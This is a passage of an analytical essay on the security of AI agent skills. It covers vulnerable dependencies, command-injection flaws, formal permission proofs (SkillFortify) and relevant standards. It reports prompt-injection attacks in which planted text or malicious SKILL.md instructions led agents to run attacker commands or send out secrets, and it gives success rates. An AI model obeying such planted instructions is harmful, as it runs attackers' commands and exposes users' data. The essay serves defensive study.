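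Ordinary packages also have outdated dependencies and careless code. Among the 3,128 skills whose dependencies could be resolved to exact versions, half used at least one version with a published flaw. In npm, such flaws usually come to light after a package is in use. But 78 percent of the affected skills had a dependency whose flaw was public before the author released the skill, by a median of 676 days across all such flaws. Six months later, authors had removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7 percent of cases.

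Hardly any of these flaws could be exploited. An attack works only if text that the agent passes to the skill reaches the faulty function in the dependency. Many skills never loaded the package, or loaded it without using that function. Li and colleagues found a usable path in 47 of 1,555 affected skills, or 3.0 percent, and most of those paths led to crashes or other problems of little use against an agent. If a registry sent skill authors all 1,555 warnings, it would mostly waste their time.

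Mistakes in a skill's own code were rarer and much more dangerous. The researchers checked each alert by hand and confirmed 315 skills that could turn text from the agent into a command on the user's machine. They tested 22 flaws of this general kind in a sandbox by feeding the input straight to the skill, and 21 worked. They also tested 14 dependency flaws, and none worked.

Agents add further risks. A skill can print a password, which then stays in the conversation, where a later prompt injection could reach it. The researchers confirmed 22 skills that did this and estimated about 125 more. Risky install commands, such as ones that download a script and run it unread, were more common. The researchers estimated that about 910 skills had one in their SKILL.md, compared with 40 that had one in their installer files. The harness doesn't run those installers automatically, but the model reads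 SKILL.md every time it uses the skill. A scanner that examines only installers would miss nearly all of these commands.

The largest new risk lay outside the skills themselves. In a test with a live agent, planted text caused the attacker's command to run for 97 of 200 skills that the scanners had flagged. In 95 of those cases, the agent copied the attacker's text into its own command line, and the shell (the program that interprets such lines) ran it before the skill started. The text reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 10 of the 200.

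The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small and now very old model, so 97 in 200 is a poor guide to current agents. The remedy, which doesn't depend on the model, is a tool that passes arguments directly to a program, without a shell to interpret them. When the researchers repeated the 97 cases with such a tool, the attack worked in 10, compared with 92 when they repeated them with the shell. Programmers have long used the same remedy against command injection on websites, so the practitioners are right here that even a risk peculiar to agents can have an old solution.

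### What a proof about a skill covers

A clean scan shows only that the scanner found nothing. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) quotes Cisco's warning about its own skill scanner: "no findings does not mean no risk." With his system, SkillFortify, he tries to offer a guarantee.

Each skill declares how much access it needs to each kind of resource, on a scale of none, read, write and admin. The analysis then works out an upper limit on what the skill could do, erring on the side of too much. If the limit stays within the declaration, the system reports the skill as safe, and Bhardwaj proves that this verdict implies

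$$\text{used}(s,r)\sqsubseteq\text{declared}(s,r)$$

for every resource $r$ whenever the skill $s$ runs. The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "no higher on the scale than". A companion theorem concerns the environment in which the skill runs. If a program there can use only the resources that something has explicitly handed to it, no skill can gain more authority than its declarations allow.

Both results hold within a model that assumes a strong attacker, who can intercept, forge, take apart and replay anything that passes along the supply chain. But the model also assumes a perfect sandbox, much as proofs about security protocols assume unbreakable encryption, and Plugin4Shell shows how real software departs from such assumptions. Bhardwaj notes that OpenClaw, Anthropic's skills and MCP all lack a formal system for declaring and enforcing what skills are allowed to do, so somebody would have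 to build one and get skill developers to use it.

In a test on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15 percent, which implies that it caught 250 malicious skills and missed 20. One of SkillFortify's more advanced techniques tracks how information flows through a skill. According to the paper's abstract, this technique found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed, but according to the introduction, it did. The abstract is more believable, since researchers have little reason to invent a failure of their own method.

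### Checking written instructions

The proof limits which resources a skill can use, but not what it uses them for. The trip-planning skill that emails passports to a stranger needs permission to read documents and send email, and a legitimate travel skill might declare exactly the same permissions. The other controls don't check purpose either. A hash shows that the sentence hasn't changed, a signature shows who published it, a cooldown gives people time to notice it, and a sandbox that allows email lets the message through.

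Instructions are also a large part of the problem. Li and colleagues cite a study of confirmed malicious skills that found 84 percent of the malicious behaviour in the instructions in SKILL.md rather than in code. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, in tests of 2,826 malicious skill files, attacks succeeded about 96 percent of the time on Gemini CLI and 72 to 74 percent of the time on the open agent Qwen Code.

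Simple text scanning works only for narrow targets. In the ClawHub study, a search for commands that download and run a script was right 95 percent of the time under an installation heading and 48 percent of the time elsewhere in the file. Searches for three other patterns, including instructions to export a secret, were wrong in all 93 cases the researchers checked, partly because they matched security warnings.

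The skill doesn't reveal whose address it is, so a useful check needs information from outside the skill. A company could keep a list of addresses that may receive customer data and have the harness enforce it, regardless of the skill's instructions. It could also require a person to approve any message to a new recipient.

### Official guidance

Official rules are much less specific than this. Bhardwaj cites the EU AI Act and the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. He reads Article 17 of the Act as requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to manage their supply-chain risks. That duty applies to companies that supply systems for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, and would not normally apply to a developer who installs a coding agent on a laptop.

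Technical standards are more relevant to the incidents. SLSA, an open-source framework, grades software by how well its build process protects provenance, but the Red Hat packages had valid SLSA provenance. CycloneDX, a format for listing a product's components, now covers AI components. A company could use such a list to find every machine with dforge-mcp 0.2.21, but only if the list includes the packages that agents add while they work.

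Trent cites a top-ten list of skill risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP rates malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical, and also lists excessive privileges, weak isolation and untrusted outside instructions. In August, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's maker published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for packaging skills with tool-server settings. A shared format could let several agents use the same scanner or lock file, though each agent would still have to verify that the code it received matches the pinned version.
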